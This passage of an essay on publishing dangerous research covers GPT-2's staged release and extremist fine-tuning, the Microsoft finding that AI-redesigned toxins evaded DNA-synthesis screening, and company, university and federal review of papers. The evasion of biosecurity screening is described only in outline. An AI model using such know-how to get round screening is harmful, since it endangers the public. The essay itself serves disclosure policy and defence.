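| Month in 2019 | Model released | Released with it |
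|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Samples of text from all four sizes, part of the training data, and a first analysis of how to detect the text |
| August | 774 million | Technical report and a model legal agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

OpenAI originally gave the two smallest sizes as 117 and 345 million parameters. In May it also began sharing the two larger models with selected partners, so restricted access ran alongside the staged release. When choosing what to release that month, it considered how easily people could produce coherent text with each size, how soon others would publish something similar, how much demand there was for good uses, and whether anyone had seen misuse.

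Partners at Cornell University studied whether readers believed GPT-2's text. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group had judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had selected some of the samples to imitate how a propagandist would work. In a later survey, readers rated the credibility of text from the three larger models out of ten, and the averages were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI took the small increase between the last two as a reason to release the full model in November.

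A centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, which showed that extremists could do the same. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the largest model's text, but the company had said in August that a working system would probably need 99.9% or more. To see why, suppose one article in 100 is machine-written and a detector is right 95% of the time about both machine-written and human-written articles. Out of 10,000 articles, it would catch 95 of the 100 machine-written ones and wrongly flag 495 of the rest, so about five in six of its alarms would be false.

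OpenAI also found no strong evidence of misuse, though it admitted that it couldn't detect all of it. This was a weak test of the largest model, because OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as the text became more coherent. People who had no use for the smaller models might still have wanted the largest one.

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five outside groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, described his attempt in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*. He spent about 200 hours and €600–800 of his own money, using computing power lent by Google, and planned to release his model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. He didn't release it on that date, and in August OpenAI reported that nobody had yet publicly released a model of that size.

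Two master's students at Brown University soon replicated GPT-2. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported in *OpenGPT-2* that the students had no earlier experience with language models and had used about $50,000 worth of computing, also provided by Google. They adapted the code for Grover, the fake-news model. OpenAI had withheld most of its dataset but had explained that it chose pages by following links that Reddit users had voted for, which was enough for the students to build a substitute in much the same way. According to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023), people were still downloading that substitute nearly 500,000 times a month that year.

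The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, complained in February that OpenAI had given a few journalists access before academics, and had published a list of dangers without rigorously assessing them. It worried that other companies would now feel free to withhold research, and asked OpenAI to give academics full access. It also rejected OpenAI's description of the decision as "responsible disclosure", another name for coordinated disclosure, because no company could fix people's willingness to believe fake news and because OpenAI had set no date for releasing the rest. Both reasons were fair in February, though OpenAI partly answered the second with its plan in May. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the company, arguing that AI research is sustainable only if researchers consider how people may misuse the models they release.

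Jack Clark, who co-wrote the original announcement, was more critical of it five years later. In *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024) writes that all the predicted misuses happened, but mostly much later and with far better models, and that they had so far mattered less than he expected. He thinks OpenAI considered what a group as skilled as itself might do, whereas misuse spread once products became very easy to use. He also regrets that the company ran too few experiments to support its list of dangers. By his estimate, the cost of training such a model had meanwhile fallen from roughly $50,000 to about $250, which made lasting control impossible.

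Clark suspects that withholding GPT-2 provoked more replications than an open release would have. He may be right, but an open release would also have given everyone the model in February, so fewer replications would not have meant fewer people with access. The stronger criticism is that a model of that size posed little danger, so GPT-2 is poor evidence of how well staged release contains a dangerous result. It was more useful as a trial of the process. Partnership on AI treats it as a pilot for publication norms, and Hugging Face, the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington took similar staged approaches with their own models. By November other groups had released larger models, and OpenAI finished the staged release mainly to provide a complete test case.

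### AI-redesigned toxins and DNA screening

Coordinated disclosure suited a 2023 result from Microsoft researchers much better, because particular companies could fix the weakness. Biologists order custom DNA from synthesis companies, which use software to check orders for sequences that encode toxins or parts of dangerous viruses. The software mostly looks for similarity to known sequences. AI design tools can greatly change a protein's sequence while preserving its shape and perhaps its function.

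The researchers were preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biological security. They used freely available tools to design altered versions of dangerous proteins, working entirely on computers, and found that the screening software could not reliably detect them. *The Paraphrase Project*, the study's web page, lists an October 2023 internal Microsoft report on the problem.

The researchers treated the finding the way computer-security researchers treat a "zero-day", a flaw that attackers could use before anyone has a fix. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, they worked confidentially for ten months with synthesis companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers to test and improve the software. The updated software detected far more of the redesigned proteins, particularly those most likely to work. The researchers waited until the updates were in wide use, and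 *Science* published the paper (Wittmann et al.) on 2 October 2025.

Even after the repair, the methods and the list of failures could help someone look for gaps, so the researchers still had to decide how much to publish. They consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted everything public so that others could reproduce and build on the work, while others urged restraint. The researchers published the paper but put the sensitive data and code under restricted access at the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit. IBBIS was launched in February 2024, partly to maintain a common system for screening DNA orders, according to *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

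IBBIS holds the material in tiers, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the most critical software. Applicants give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts decides whether the request is legitimate. Approved applicants sign an agreement suited to the material, which includes a promise of confidentiality. IBBIS can make material public when the risk falls, and there is a plan to pass the collection to another trusted organisation if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave it an endowment to pay for the work indefinitely.

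Wittmann's team submitted its manuscript to *Science* with a working system for sharing the withheld details, whereas nobody had found a practical way to share those missing from the bird-flu papers. The team's case was also easier because the companies that most urgently needed the details had already helped with the repair. Microsoft believes *Science* was the first leading journal to formally endorse tiered access for an information hazard.

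The arrangement has weaknesses. The published paper still reveals that redesign can defeat screening, and the design tools remain freely available. IBBIS is also not an entirely neutral custodian of the data. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the authors' institutions and again directs data requests to it. A critic who wants to check the findings must therefore apply to an organisation with a stake in them. An outside member on the committee, or a right of appeal, would reduce that problem.

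The 2026 study gave the updated software a harder test. Two of the four tools performed well without further changes, and newer versions of the other two did better than before. A separate laboratory study with harmless proteins suggested that current design tools may not be good enough to make a protein that both works and evades the updated screening. Wittmann and colleagues expect this protection to weaken as design tools improve, and they call for software that predicts what a sequence does instead of what it resembles. The ten months of private work therefore produced a fix that will need replacing, which is a good reason to keep the most useful details restricted even after it is in place.

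### Tiers for biological data and tools

IBBIS decides who can access the files of particular studies. Several proposals from 2026 would extend this approach to whole classes of biological data and software, so that authors wouldn't have to invent a scheme for each paper.

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), sets out risk levels for software tools, criteria for deciding who counts as a legitimate user, and ways of verifying users. It draws on interviews with more than 20 experts. Its two main principles are that access should depend on a tool's risk level and that security should be balanced against fair access. NTI adds that controlling access makes other safeguards harder to remove. Someone who has downloaded a tool can strip out its built-in limits, which is much harder for someone who only uses it on another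 organisation's computers.

Bloomfield and colleagues, writing in *Science*, proposed a system of "Biosecurity Data Levels" for data. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) compares this system with the NTI framework and describes the two as complementary. Judd (2026) argues in a policy memo that the US government should build shared infrastructure for such controls. Federal biological data sit in many separate repositories, and AI models can now combine them in ways that their designers never planned for. An author can easily miss this danger, because a dataset may be harmless alone but open to misuse when combined with others.

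How much data to restrict is still unsettled. Jaime Yassif of NTI favours tiered restrictions over an all-or-nothing rule, and focuses on the very large datasets that scientists will produce in the coming years to train more powerful models. This approach seems sensible, but Yassif leaves open whether controls should cover only data about human pathogens or a much wider range.

The more kinds of data the controls cover, the more they would slow ordinary science. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) considers whether they would have done so in the early weeks of the pandemic, when laboratories everywhere needed data on a new human virus, the kind of data such controls might restrict. A workable scheme would need a quick way to lift controls in an emergency and someone with the authority to use it.

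### Matching the form to the result

The best choice depends mostly on how soon others will have the result and whether anyone can repair the weakness it exposes. Authors can combine options from the table, as Wittmann's team did when they first disclosed the weakness privately and later restricted access to the data.

| Form of release | Conditions that favour it | Conditions that count against it |
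|---|---|---|
| Full publication | The likely harm is small, or many defenders can use the result at once | The harm would be severe and nobody could prevent it |
| Delay | Defenders are already preparing and need a known amount of time | Nobody will use the time, or a rival is about to publish |
| Staged release | The result comes in weaker and stronger versions, and authors can measure misuse between stages | The first stage gives away the essential idea |
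| Details removed | The danger lies in specific data that readers don't need in order to understand the finding | An expert could easily fill the gap, or defenders need the details |
| Restricted access | A limited, identifiable group needs the details, and someone will pay for vetting | Very many people need them quickly |
| Coordinated disclosure | Known people can repair the weakness before attackers are likely to find it | No repair exists, or the repairers refuse to act |
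| Announcement only | The public needs a warning, and knowing that the result is possible helps attackers little | Proof that it is possible is most of what a rival lacks |
| Silence | The harm would be severe, defenders could do nothing with a warning, and few others are close to the result | Others will soon find it, or people are already exposed to a danger they could avoid |

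## How companies decide what their researchers may publish

Researchers who work for a company can rarely choose among these forms of release by themselves. Their employer usually owns the work and expects them to submit it to pre-publication review, in which someone else checks the finished result. The reviewers may want to keep a dangerous method from people who would misuse it. They also protect the company's trade secrets, legal position and reputation.

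### The usual path of a company paper

Companies order the steps differently and sometimes combine them, but a paper that bears on a company's products can expect most of these checks.

| Check | What the reviewer looks for | Whom it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | Whether the work is sound and worth more of the team's time | The team |
| Legal | Trade secrets, broken contracts, statements that someone could use in a lawsuit | The company |
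| Patents | Inventions to register before anyone describes them in public | The company |
| Communications and policy | How journalists, customers and regulators will read the paper | The company |
| Safety or security | Possible misuse, and flaws that someone should repair first | Users and the public |
| Final approval | Whether the authors have met the objections, and whether the timing suits the company | Whomever the approver puts first |

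A patent check can delay a paper for reasons unrelated to danger. In most countries, inventors who describe an invention publicly before applying for a patent lose the right to one, so lawyers may ask for a few weeks to file before the paper is published.

Companies disclose little about how they make these decisions, and outsiders know much of the common practice only in general terms. The fullest account of a company's routine comes from a December 2020 Reuters report, in which Dave and Dastin cite eight current and former Google employees who described a standard review of papers for problems such as the disclosure of trade secrets. Outsiders generally don't know who gives the final approval, how long the review takes or what share of papers fail.

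Companies explain more clearly in public how they approve models than who can stop a worrying paper and on what grounds. OpenAI (2025) describes a Safety Advisory Group that assesses risks and advises the company's leaders, and a board committee that can delay a major model release until the company has resolved safety concerns. Anthropic publishes a system card on the abilities and risks of each model it releases, and expects to publish a broader risk report every three to six months.

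### What the laboratories have said about publishing less

In its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles from the year before GPT-2, OpenAI wrote that it published most of its AI research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It also expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. The Charter doesn't list the concerns that would count. OpenAI also promised in it to minimise conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders, which is relevant to any reviewer who owns shares in the company.

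Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives a more specific rule. The company generally doesn't publish capabilities research because it does "not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". This research makes AI systems better at tasks in general, for instance by making language models more efficient. The document distinguishes it from "alignment capabilities" research, which develops ways to train systems to be more helpful, honest and harmless, and from "alignment science", which examines how well those methods work.

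The rule is hard to apply to research that could fit more than one type. Anthropic's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind they prefer. The technique makes models better behaved and easier to sell. People in AI safety still argue about whether developing it was safety research, though Anthropic believes it was. Whoever classifies the next technique like this has a lot of freedom to decide whether to publish it.

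The rule also suits Anthropic commercially. Competitors would benefit from reading about a cheaper way to train a model, so a firm with no interest in safety would withhold many of the same papers. Faster progress across the field is also a much vaguer harm than a forged signature or a nerve agent. None of this makes the reason insincere. Anthropic trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and at first used it for safety research instead of releasing it to the public. That choice probably lost the company customers, so it is better evidence of a safety motive than withholding papers is.

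*Career Update* (Carlini, 2025) describes a similar practice but explains it differently. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, was about to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic and had spent more than twenty hours talking to people there. By this account, Anthropic thinks that companies shouldn't compete over safety, so it treats safety work as research and publishes it. It doesn't regard training the best models or designing products as research, so it doesn't publish that work. Carlini admits to having received special treatment and doesn't know whether others would get the same assurances. An author who wants an exception would have to show that a paper won't speed up the field under the 2023 rule, or that it isn't product work under Carlini's version.

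Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published detailed rules for approving papers since then. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, that there was "so much commercial pressure" that companies could no longer share some things as openly. He called this a shame but understandable. He also thought slower progress might be a good thing, because society has a lot to sort out before AI becomes much more capable.

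Commercial secrecy can therefore slow the field, as Anthropic intends its safety rule to do. The motive still matters, because it determines which papers a company holds back. A reviewer who is protecting sales will block an unflattering test of the company's own model, even though blocking it does nothing to slow the field, and may approve a paper on a dangerous method that no competitor wants.

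### Google's review of "sensitive topics"

Google added a further round of review in 2020. Three employees told Dave and Dastin that it began in June. On internal web pages, Google asked researchers to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before studying certain subjects. These included face analysis, sentiment analysis (software that estimates people's feelings or opinions) and sorting people by race, gender or political affiliation. Other subjects were the oil industry, China, Iran, Israel, COVID-19, insurance, religion, self-driving vehicles and bias in Google's own services.

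Some of these subjects carry an obvious risk of misuse, since a government could use face analysis to pick out members of a minority. Others, such as the oil industry and insurance, are not usually considered information hazards. But all of the subjects could cause trouble for Google. The company more or less gave this as its reason on one of the internal pages, where it warned that "seemingly inoffensive projects" increasingly raised ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues.

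Dave and Dastin identified three papers that changed after company reviewers or managers intervened.

| Subject of the paper | In the draft | In the published version |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that recommend content, as YouTube does | Concerns about disinformation, unfair results, too little variety and political polarisation | The systems can promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content; no Google products named |
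| Understanding a foreign language | A plainer reference to mistakes by Google Translate | The authors used Google Translate, and elsewhere mention fixing inaccurate translations |
| AI that repeats its training data | An explanation of how this could infringe copyright or break European privacy law | The finding, without the legal risks |

For the first paper, a senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they need not hide from the real challenges. The third paper is the most useful example for a study of dangerous results. It showed that AI could reproduce personal data and a page from a Harry Potter novel, both of which developers had collected from the internet. Someone could conceivably use that finding to extract people's details from a model. Yet the reported change, made after more than 100 emails between researchers and reviewers,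 was to the discussion of the law. It made the paper less awkward for companies that train such models but did not further protect the people whose data the models had memorised.

The evidence for these three cases is fairly strong, because the reporters saw a draft, heard internal correspondence and interviewed staff. But it gives little indication of how often such cases occurred. Jeff Dean, a Google senior vice president, said the company had produced more than 200 papers on responsible AI in a year, among more than 1,000 projects in total. Google declined to comment on the Reuters report, though Dean said that month that the company was improving its review process because too many checks could become cumbersome. Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's AI ethics team with Timnit Gebru until Gebru's disputed departure that December, objected more to the grounds for refusal than to the number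 of checks. Mitchell warned of "a serious problem of censorship" if Google stopped appropriate research for reasons unrelated to good peer review.

### The embargo at Google DeepMind

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made publishing much harder. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper that the aim was to protect the company's lead in AI, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The changes included a six-month embargo and a requirement to get several approvals, according to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). The embargo applied to "strategic" papers about generative AI, which produces content such as text and images.

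Companies may have commercial reasons to withhold a paper that isn't dangerous. Google's 2017 "transformer" paper introduced the design on which OpenAI later built its GPT models. Google would have been better off commercially keeping the design to itself, so the paper was what Bostrom calls a competitiveness hazard. One DeepMind researcher, quoted in Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, could not imagine the company giving the paper away now.

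The scientists also described papers that DeepMind had blocked outright. Berkowitz mentions two in *Shifting Tides*. One compared Google's Gemini models unfavourably with OpenAI's GPT-4. The other revealed vulnerabilities in ChatGPT, and DeepMind reportedly blocked it to avoid looking hostile towards a competitor. DeepMind replied that it follows responsible disclosure, giving companies time to fix flaws before it publishes them. It also argued that the new process helps researchers by telling them early which work they can publish, and pointed out that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year.

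These accounts all derive from one newspaper article with anonymous sources, so their agreement adds little evidence. Carlini's essay is separate evidence, because it was signed and appeared about four weeks before the article. Carlini had spent seven years at Google and wrote that getting papers approved had become so much harder that the only way to publish was to force papers through "regardless of what the rules say". Carlini blamed DeepMind's leaders for not sharing the belief that research on security flaws should be open by default, but kept the details of the complaints private. The essay therefore supports the claim that approval became harder, but it doesn't confirm the embargo or that either paper was blocked.

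Restrictions on publishing also affect which researchers stay. One scientist quoted in ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* called a ban on publishing "a career killer", and some said it was the direct reason they left. If the researchers who care most about publishing leave, fewer people at the company will be inclined to challenge a refusal.

### OpenAI's economic research

The dispute at OpenAI concerned research on how AI affects jobs and the economy, which has no obvious harmful use. Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher, left the company in September 2025. In December, Wired described a farewell message in which Cunningham wrote of a tension between rigorous research and serving as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". According to eWeek's summary of Wired's account, *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), at least one other member of the team had left. Anonymous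 insiders thought the company had grown wary of publishing on harms such as job losses and preferred positive findings, such as an estimate that its AI saves users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

The team's place in the company made the suspicion easier to believe. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* notes that the team's head, chief economist Aaron Chatterji, reported to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. Lehane is a veteran lobbyist with a reputation for damage control, and his job includes making the company look good to governments.

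OpenAI denied suppressing anything. Its spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, told Wired that the company had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji and that the work covered disruption as well as benefits. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, wrote to staff that OpenAI should still talk about hard subjects. But he argued that because the company puts AI into the world, "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes".

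The following spring, Sun's New York Times essay *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?* (2026) cited multiple sources who said Lehane and his team "appeared to deprioritize" research that might produce unflattering results. The subjects included AI's environmental impact, differences in ChatGPT use between men and women and between urban and rural areas, how ChatGPT guides career decisions, and long-run economic forecasts. An employee recalled Lehane saying that OpenAI would not release anything about a problem until it had a solution. Lehane told Sun that the economists on the global affairs team should inform policy rather than do "niche" academic work.

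Coordinated disclosure doesn't justify withholding research on job displacement until there is a solution. Attackers can exploit an unrepaired software flaw, but nobody can use the news that AI is displacing accountants to displace them faster. Governments, schools and the workers themselves are best placed to respond, and they can't start until they know. Publishing the research alerts them, just as a private warning alerts the people who can repair a software flaw.

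In *AI Politics 13*, Saunders reads Sun's essay as evidence that Lehane "killed or sidelined" the studies, and suggests that OpenAI produced forecasts and withheld them. Sun's wording doesn't go that far. Deprioritising a study can mean giving it fewer people, postponing it or never starting it, so there may be no finished paper to withhold. That makes the complaint harder to check but no less serious, because a review of manuscripts won't reveal questions that nobody had time to study.

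OpenAI still publishes on AI's effect on jobs. Its *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), which the company listed under Global Affairs five days before Sun's essay appeared, sorts 921 occupations covering 148 million American jobs by whether they face automation, reorganisation, growth or little change. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, reports shifting demand for freelance services and larger budgets for AI-related projects. These publications show that OpenAI does not forbid publishing on job losses, but they can't settle a complaint about work that outsiders have never seen.

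Sun found Anthropic's researchers less afraid to report bad news. The company published a finding that a small but growing share of users let Claude make their most personal decisions and often regret it. It also published an experiment in which junior engineers who used AI coding tools were not much faster and understood their work less well. Saunders cautions that Anthropic's brand rests partly on publishing such results. Even so, its annualised revenue grew from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion by the following April, so publishing them did no obvious commercial damage.

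### The case for company control

A company often knows things about a result that no outside reviewer could. It can test whether a new attack works on models it has not released, see whether anyone is already using the attack against its products, and tell how close its engineers are to fixing the flaw. If the flawed model runs on the company's own servers, only the company can fix it.

The company also bears much of the legal risk. If a paper exposes personal data or a partner's secrets, the people harmed will probably sue the employer before they sue the conference. A manager can hold a paper the day someone notices a problem, whereas the American government's advisers took months to settle their advice on the bird-flu manuscripts. Company review also offers some protection against the unilateralist's curse, since an author who wrongly thinks a result is safe can't release it alone.

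These arguments are strongest for security flaws and weak for economic research, where the company's special knowledge is mostly data about its own users and publishing a paper has no urgent consequences. Liability is also an unreliable guide to danger, because it makes a company careful about harms it could be sued for, such as a breach of privacy, but much less careful about harms spread thinly over the public. It can even encourage a company to stay silent about a risk, because a published admission may be used as evidence in court.

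### The case against it

The main objection to company review is that the company has an interest in the outcome. This can distort even honest reviewers' decisions. They can easily picture a bad headline, an angry customer or a call from a regulator, while the benefits of publication go to strangers. Reviewers who are unsure will therefore tend to decide against publication.

Outsiders cannot correct for this, because they don't know what the company withheld. Suppose a company runs 20 sound studies of its product, and 10 find benefits while 10 find harms. If it publishes all the favourable studies and two of the others, readers will conclude that 83% of the evidence is favourable when it is evenly divided. Peer review won't reveal the problem, since every published paper is accurate. Saunders compares this with the drug industry, where companies left failed clinical trials unpublished for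 decades until reforms forced them to disclose more.

Secrecy may also fail to keep results from competitors. Staff at leading AI companies often told Albergotti that researchers change employers so quickly that the companies might as well publish. Hassabis disagrees and thinks secrecy slows the field. But to the extent that the staff are right, withholding a paper mainly keeps it from universities, small firms and anyone who might have checked it.

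Some of the benefits lost by withholding research could be large. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that more than two million researchers in 190 countries have used AlphaFold2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the AI company Iris.ai, told The Next Web that it was hard to imagine DeepMind releasing such a project so readily under the new rules. Abildgaard's company builds AI for science and stands to gain from free research. The reported embargo also concerned generative AI, whereas AlphaFold is a scientific tool. The worry is still reasonable, because nobody can measure the value of unpublished research.

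### Five tests for a safety reason

A company can refuse to publish a paper for both safety and commercial reasons, and its reviewers may not know which mattered more. Outsiders can't see the company's motives, but they can ask how it reached its decision. A company worried about safety should be able to provide the following five things fairly easily, while one protecting its sales will usually find at least some of them awkward to provide.

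1. A named harm. The reviewer states what someone could do with the result and who would suffer. Words such as "strategic" or "sensitive" are not enough, and neither is damage to the company's reputation.
2. A named reviewer without a product stake. Someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on the product assesses the harm and signs the decision. Many employees of AI companies own shares, so this person may have to come from outside.
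3. An end date. The restriction ends on a stated day or after a stated event, such as a repair. If the danger has no foreseeable end, as with a recipe for a nerve agent, the company sets a date to reconsider.
4. A written record. The company records its reason and any changes to the text when it makes the decision, so that someone can later compare the reason with what happened. The record should include proposed studies that the company turned down.
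5. An appeal. The authors can take the decision to someone who had no part in it and who can overturn it.

The tests work best together. An end date is weak evidence that a company is withholding research for safety, because a purely commercial embargo can have one too. It is also easy to invent a harm, so the reviewer should also have to estimate how soon a misuser would get the knowledge anyway. If describing the harm would itself be dangerous, the company can keep the record confidential and let a trusted outsider read it.

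These steps may be too slow when a dangerous result needs a decision within hours. In that case, a company could hold the paper first and complete the other steps within a fixed time, perhaps two weeks. The tests should be manageable because they apply only to papers that a company restricts on safety grounds. Companies may still keep ordinary trade secrets, but the tests make it harder to pass one off as a safety measure.

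Microsoft's handling of its DNA screening study shows that a company can do well on several of these criteria. The researchers could describe the harm precisely, they waited for a specific fix before publishing, and outside experts advised them on what to withhold. A named body, the vetting committee at IBBIS, oversees the remaining restrictions, although it has ties to the researchers.

### Applying the tests to DeepMind

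DeepMind's embargo had an end date, but the public accounts don't show that it passed any of the other four tests. The scientists said its purpose was competitive and mentioned no harm to anyone outside Google. They described having to persuade several colleagues, but not a reviewer who was independent of the company's products, and no record or right of appeal has been made public. The fixed six-month period is also better suited to keeping ahead of a competitor than to safety. Defenders need a few weeks to repair some flaws and years to repair others, so a delay meant to protect people would vary with the paper.

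The blocked comparison of Gemini with GPT-4 would not have helped anyone harm the public. Readers who learned that a competitor's model performs better could switch to it, which would hurt only Google.

The paper on ChatGPT's vulnerabilities is a harder case, because attackers could have used an unrepaired flaw against ChatGPT's users. DeepMind's reply would fully justify a delay, but not a permanent refusal, because responsible disclosure ends in publication. A wish to avoid looking hostile is also not a safety reason. Both accounts could be true, since a company can have a sound general policy and still block a particular paper for some other reason. The matter would be much easier to settle if DeepMind disclosed when it told OpenAI about the flaws, what publication date the two companies agreed on, and whether the researchers were free to publish after the repair. It could do this without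 describing any of the vulnerabilities.

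## How universities handle results that could be misused

A professor who found security flaws in ChatGPT could usually post a paper about them online without asking anyone at the university. Universities review grant proposals, laboratory safety and the treatment of volunteers, but few have anything like a company's approval process for papers. The authors normally decide among themselves whether a finished result is safe to publish.

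### Why professors decide for themselves

Academic freedom is the principle that scholars choose what to study and publish what they find without approval from their employer, a sponsor or the state. The German constitution guarantees it. According to *Research and Knowledge Security*, guidance from the German cybersecurity research centre ATHENE, the state may limit research only to protect another constitutional value, and only by proportionate means. American universities write the principle into their rules and into contracts with the companies, foundations and agencies that sponsor research.

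Those contracts commonly let a sponsor read a paper before publication but not block it. Stanford University's *Openness in Research* allows a delay of up to 90 days for patent applications or the sponsor's comments, as long as there was no reason at the start to expect the sponsor to suppress the results. The University of Oregon's *Proprietary Research* policy sets the limit at 60 days and rules out contract terms that give a sponsor "veto or censorship authority". The University of Michigan's *Sponsored Project Lifecycle* counts a delay as a restriction on publication only after 180 days. Brown University refuses money from any sponsor whose permission the researcher would need to publish, but it accepts delays of up to 18 months for multi-site clinical research, where a committee handles joint publications.

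A sponsor can usually have its own confidential information removed from a paper. The University of Utah's *Policies & Compliance* allows a sponsor to identify such information and ask the researchers to remove it, and to point out inventions that need protection. A company that lent a secret formula for an experiment could therefore keep it out of the paper. The company could also suggest a more positive tone, as a Google manager did with the paper on recommendation systems, but university researchers could ignore the suggestion.

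Universities also have a legal reason to refuse restrictions on publication, because by accepting them they can lose the exemption from US export controls for fundamental research. These rules protect researchers well from a sponsor who dislikes a finding, but they do very little to stop a dangerous paper from being published. Sponsors can usually delay publication by two or three months, which is enough time to file a patent application but can be too short to fix a security problem. Microsoft and its partners needed ten months to improve DNA screening software. A sponsor who foresaw that kind of problem could use the delay to persuade the professor to wait longer, but could not insist on it.

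### What human-subjects boards leave out

The best-known university review is done by the institutional review board (IRB), which must approve a study before researchers can collect data from people. Its purpose is to protect those participants. Congress required such boards in 1974, after the public learned of abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. The Belmont Report of 1979 set out the ethical principles behind the boards' rules.

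Under US regulations, institutional review boards should leave out the "possible long-range effects" of applying a study's findings when they weigh its risks (45 CFR 46.111(a)(2), quoted in Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*). Suppose researchers test whether a chatbot can talk volunteers out of voting. The board would check that the volunteers consented and that their data were secure, but not whether a political party could use the published method on millions of people.

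Much AI research never reaches an institutional review board (IRB). Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021) explain in *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* that IRBs such as Stanford's do not regard a study of an algorithm as research on human subjects. A university group that repeated the MegaSyn experiment would have no human subjects, so an IRB would have nothing to review.

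The limit is reasonable because almost any finding could eventually hurt somebody, and a board that could refuse studies on that ground could stop research because its conclusions might be politically unwelcome. IRBs also approve a study's plan before anyone has collected data, which is too early to judge its results. Simply removing the limit would give them a much larger task without the information or expertise to do it.

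### Federal rules for dangerous biology

Biologists face a further review that AI researchers mostly do not. The US government's 2024 policy combined previously separate rules for dual-use research of concern and for work on pathogens with enhanced potential to cause a pandemic. It used lists to define what universities had to review. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, the policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days.

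The replacement took more than 14 months. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, replaces the lists with a judgment about risk. It bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, defined as research that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways and could seriously harm society. These include making the agent spread more easily, changing which species it infects, and helping it resist treatment. The 2011 bird-flu experiments would almost certainly have needed review under this definition and might have been ineligible for federal money.

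Lead researchers first judge whether the rules apply to their project and confirm their judgment in writing. If the rules might apply, a committee of at least five people with expertise in the life sciences and no conflicts of interest analyses the project's risks and benefits with them. A single federal review body then examines the projects that an agency wants to fund. It should normally make a recommendation within 90 days, and each year it can audit up to a quarter of the cases in which researchers declared that the rules did not apply. Universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up their committees.

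Much of this depends on researchers noticing the danger, which the MegaSyn team did not do until someone asked. The audits should help, and the penalties might too, because a laboratory that fails to recognise and report dangerous work can lose its funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. But harsh penalties may also lead researchers to avoid useful projects that come close to counting as dangerous. The older system was too lenient. The magazine Reason (2025) reports that the federal panel set up under a 2017 policy reviewed only a handful of experiments and allowed almost all of them.

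For AI, the most important part of the new policy is its treatment of computational work. The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even when researchers use software to design new biological agents, unless a listed foreign country, institution or person is involved. The rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make a dangerous agent designed on a computer. The White House science office will convene a group to follow developments where AI meets biology. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) describes this approach as monitoring rather than a ban.

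This boundary makes sense for preventing laboratory accidents, because a virus cannot escape from a computer design, but it makes much less sense for publication, because the design is what a misuser would want. The government acknowledges elsewhere in the same policy that the harm to society "could include an information hazard", and it requires researchers to consider informational risks. Yet a professor who redesigned toxins on a computer, as the Microsoft researchers did, could probably publish the sequences without the federal body seeing them.

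The policy barely covers finished papers, even for laboratory work. Journals "could consider" stricter review of risky manuscripts, and authors must describe their precautions if a journal asks. Researchers are more tightly controlled by the risk-reduction plan they agree to when they accept funding. The plan can limit how they share information or require them to warn a journal before submitting, and breaking it can bring the same penalties as other violations. Universities must also avoid releasing information that compromises national security, but the policy does not specify who decides whether a paper would do so.

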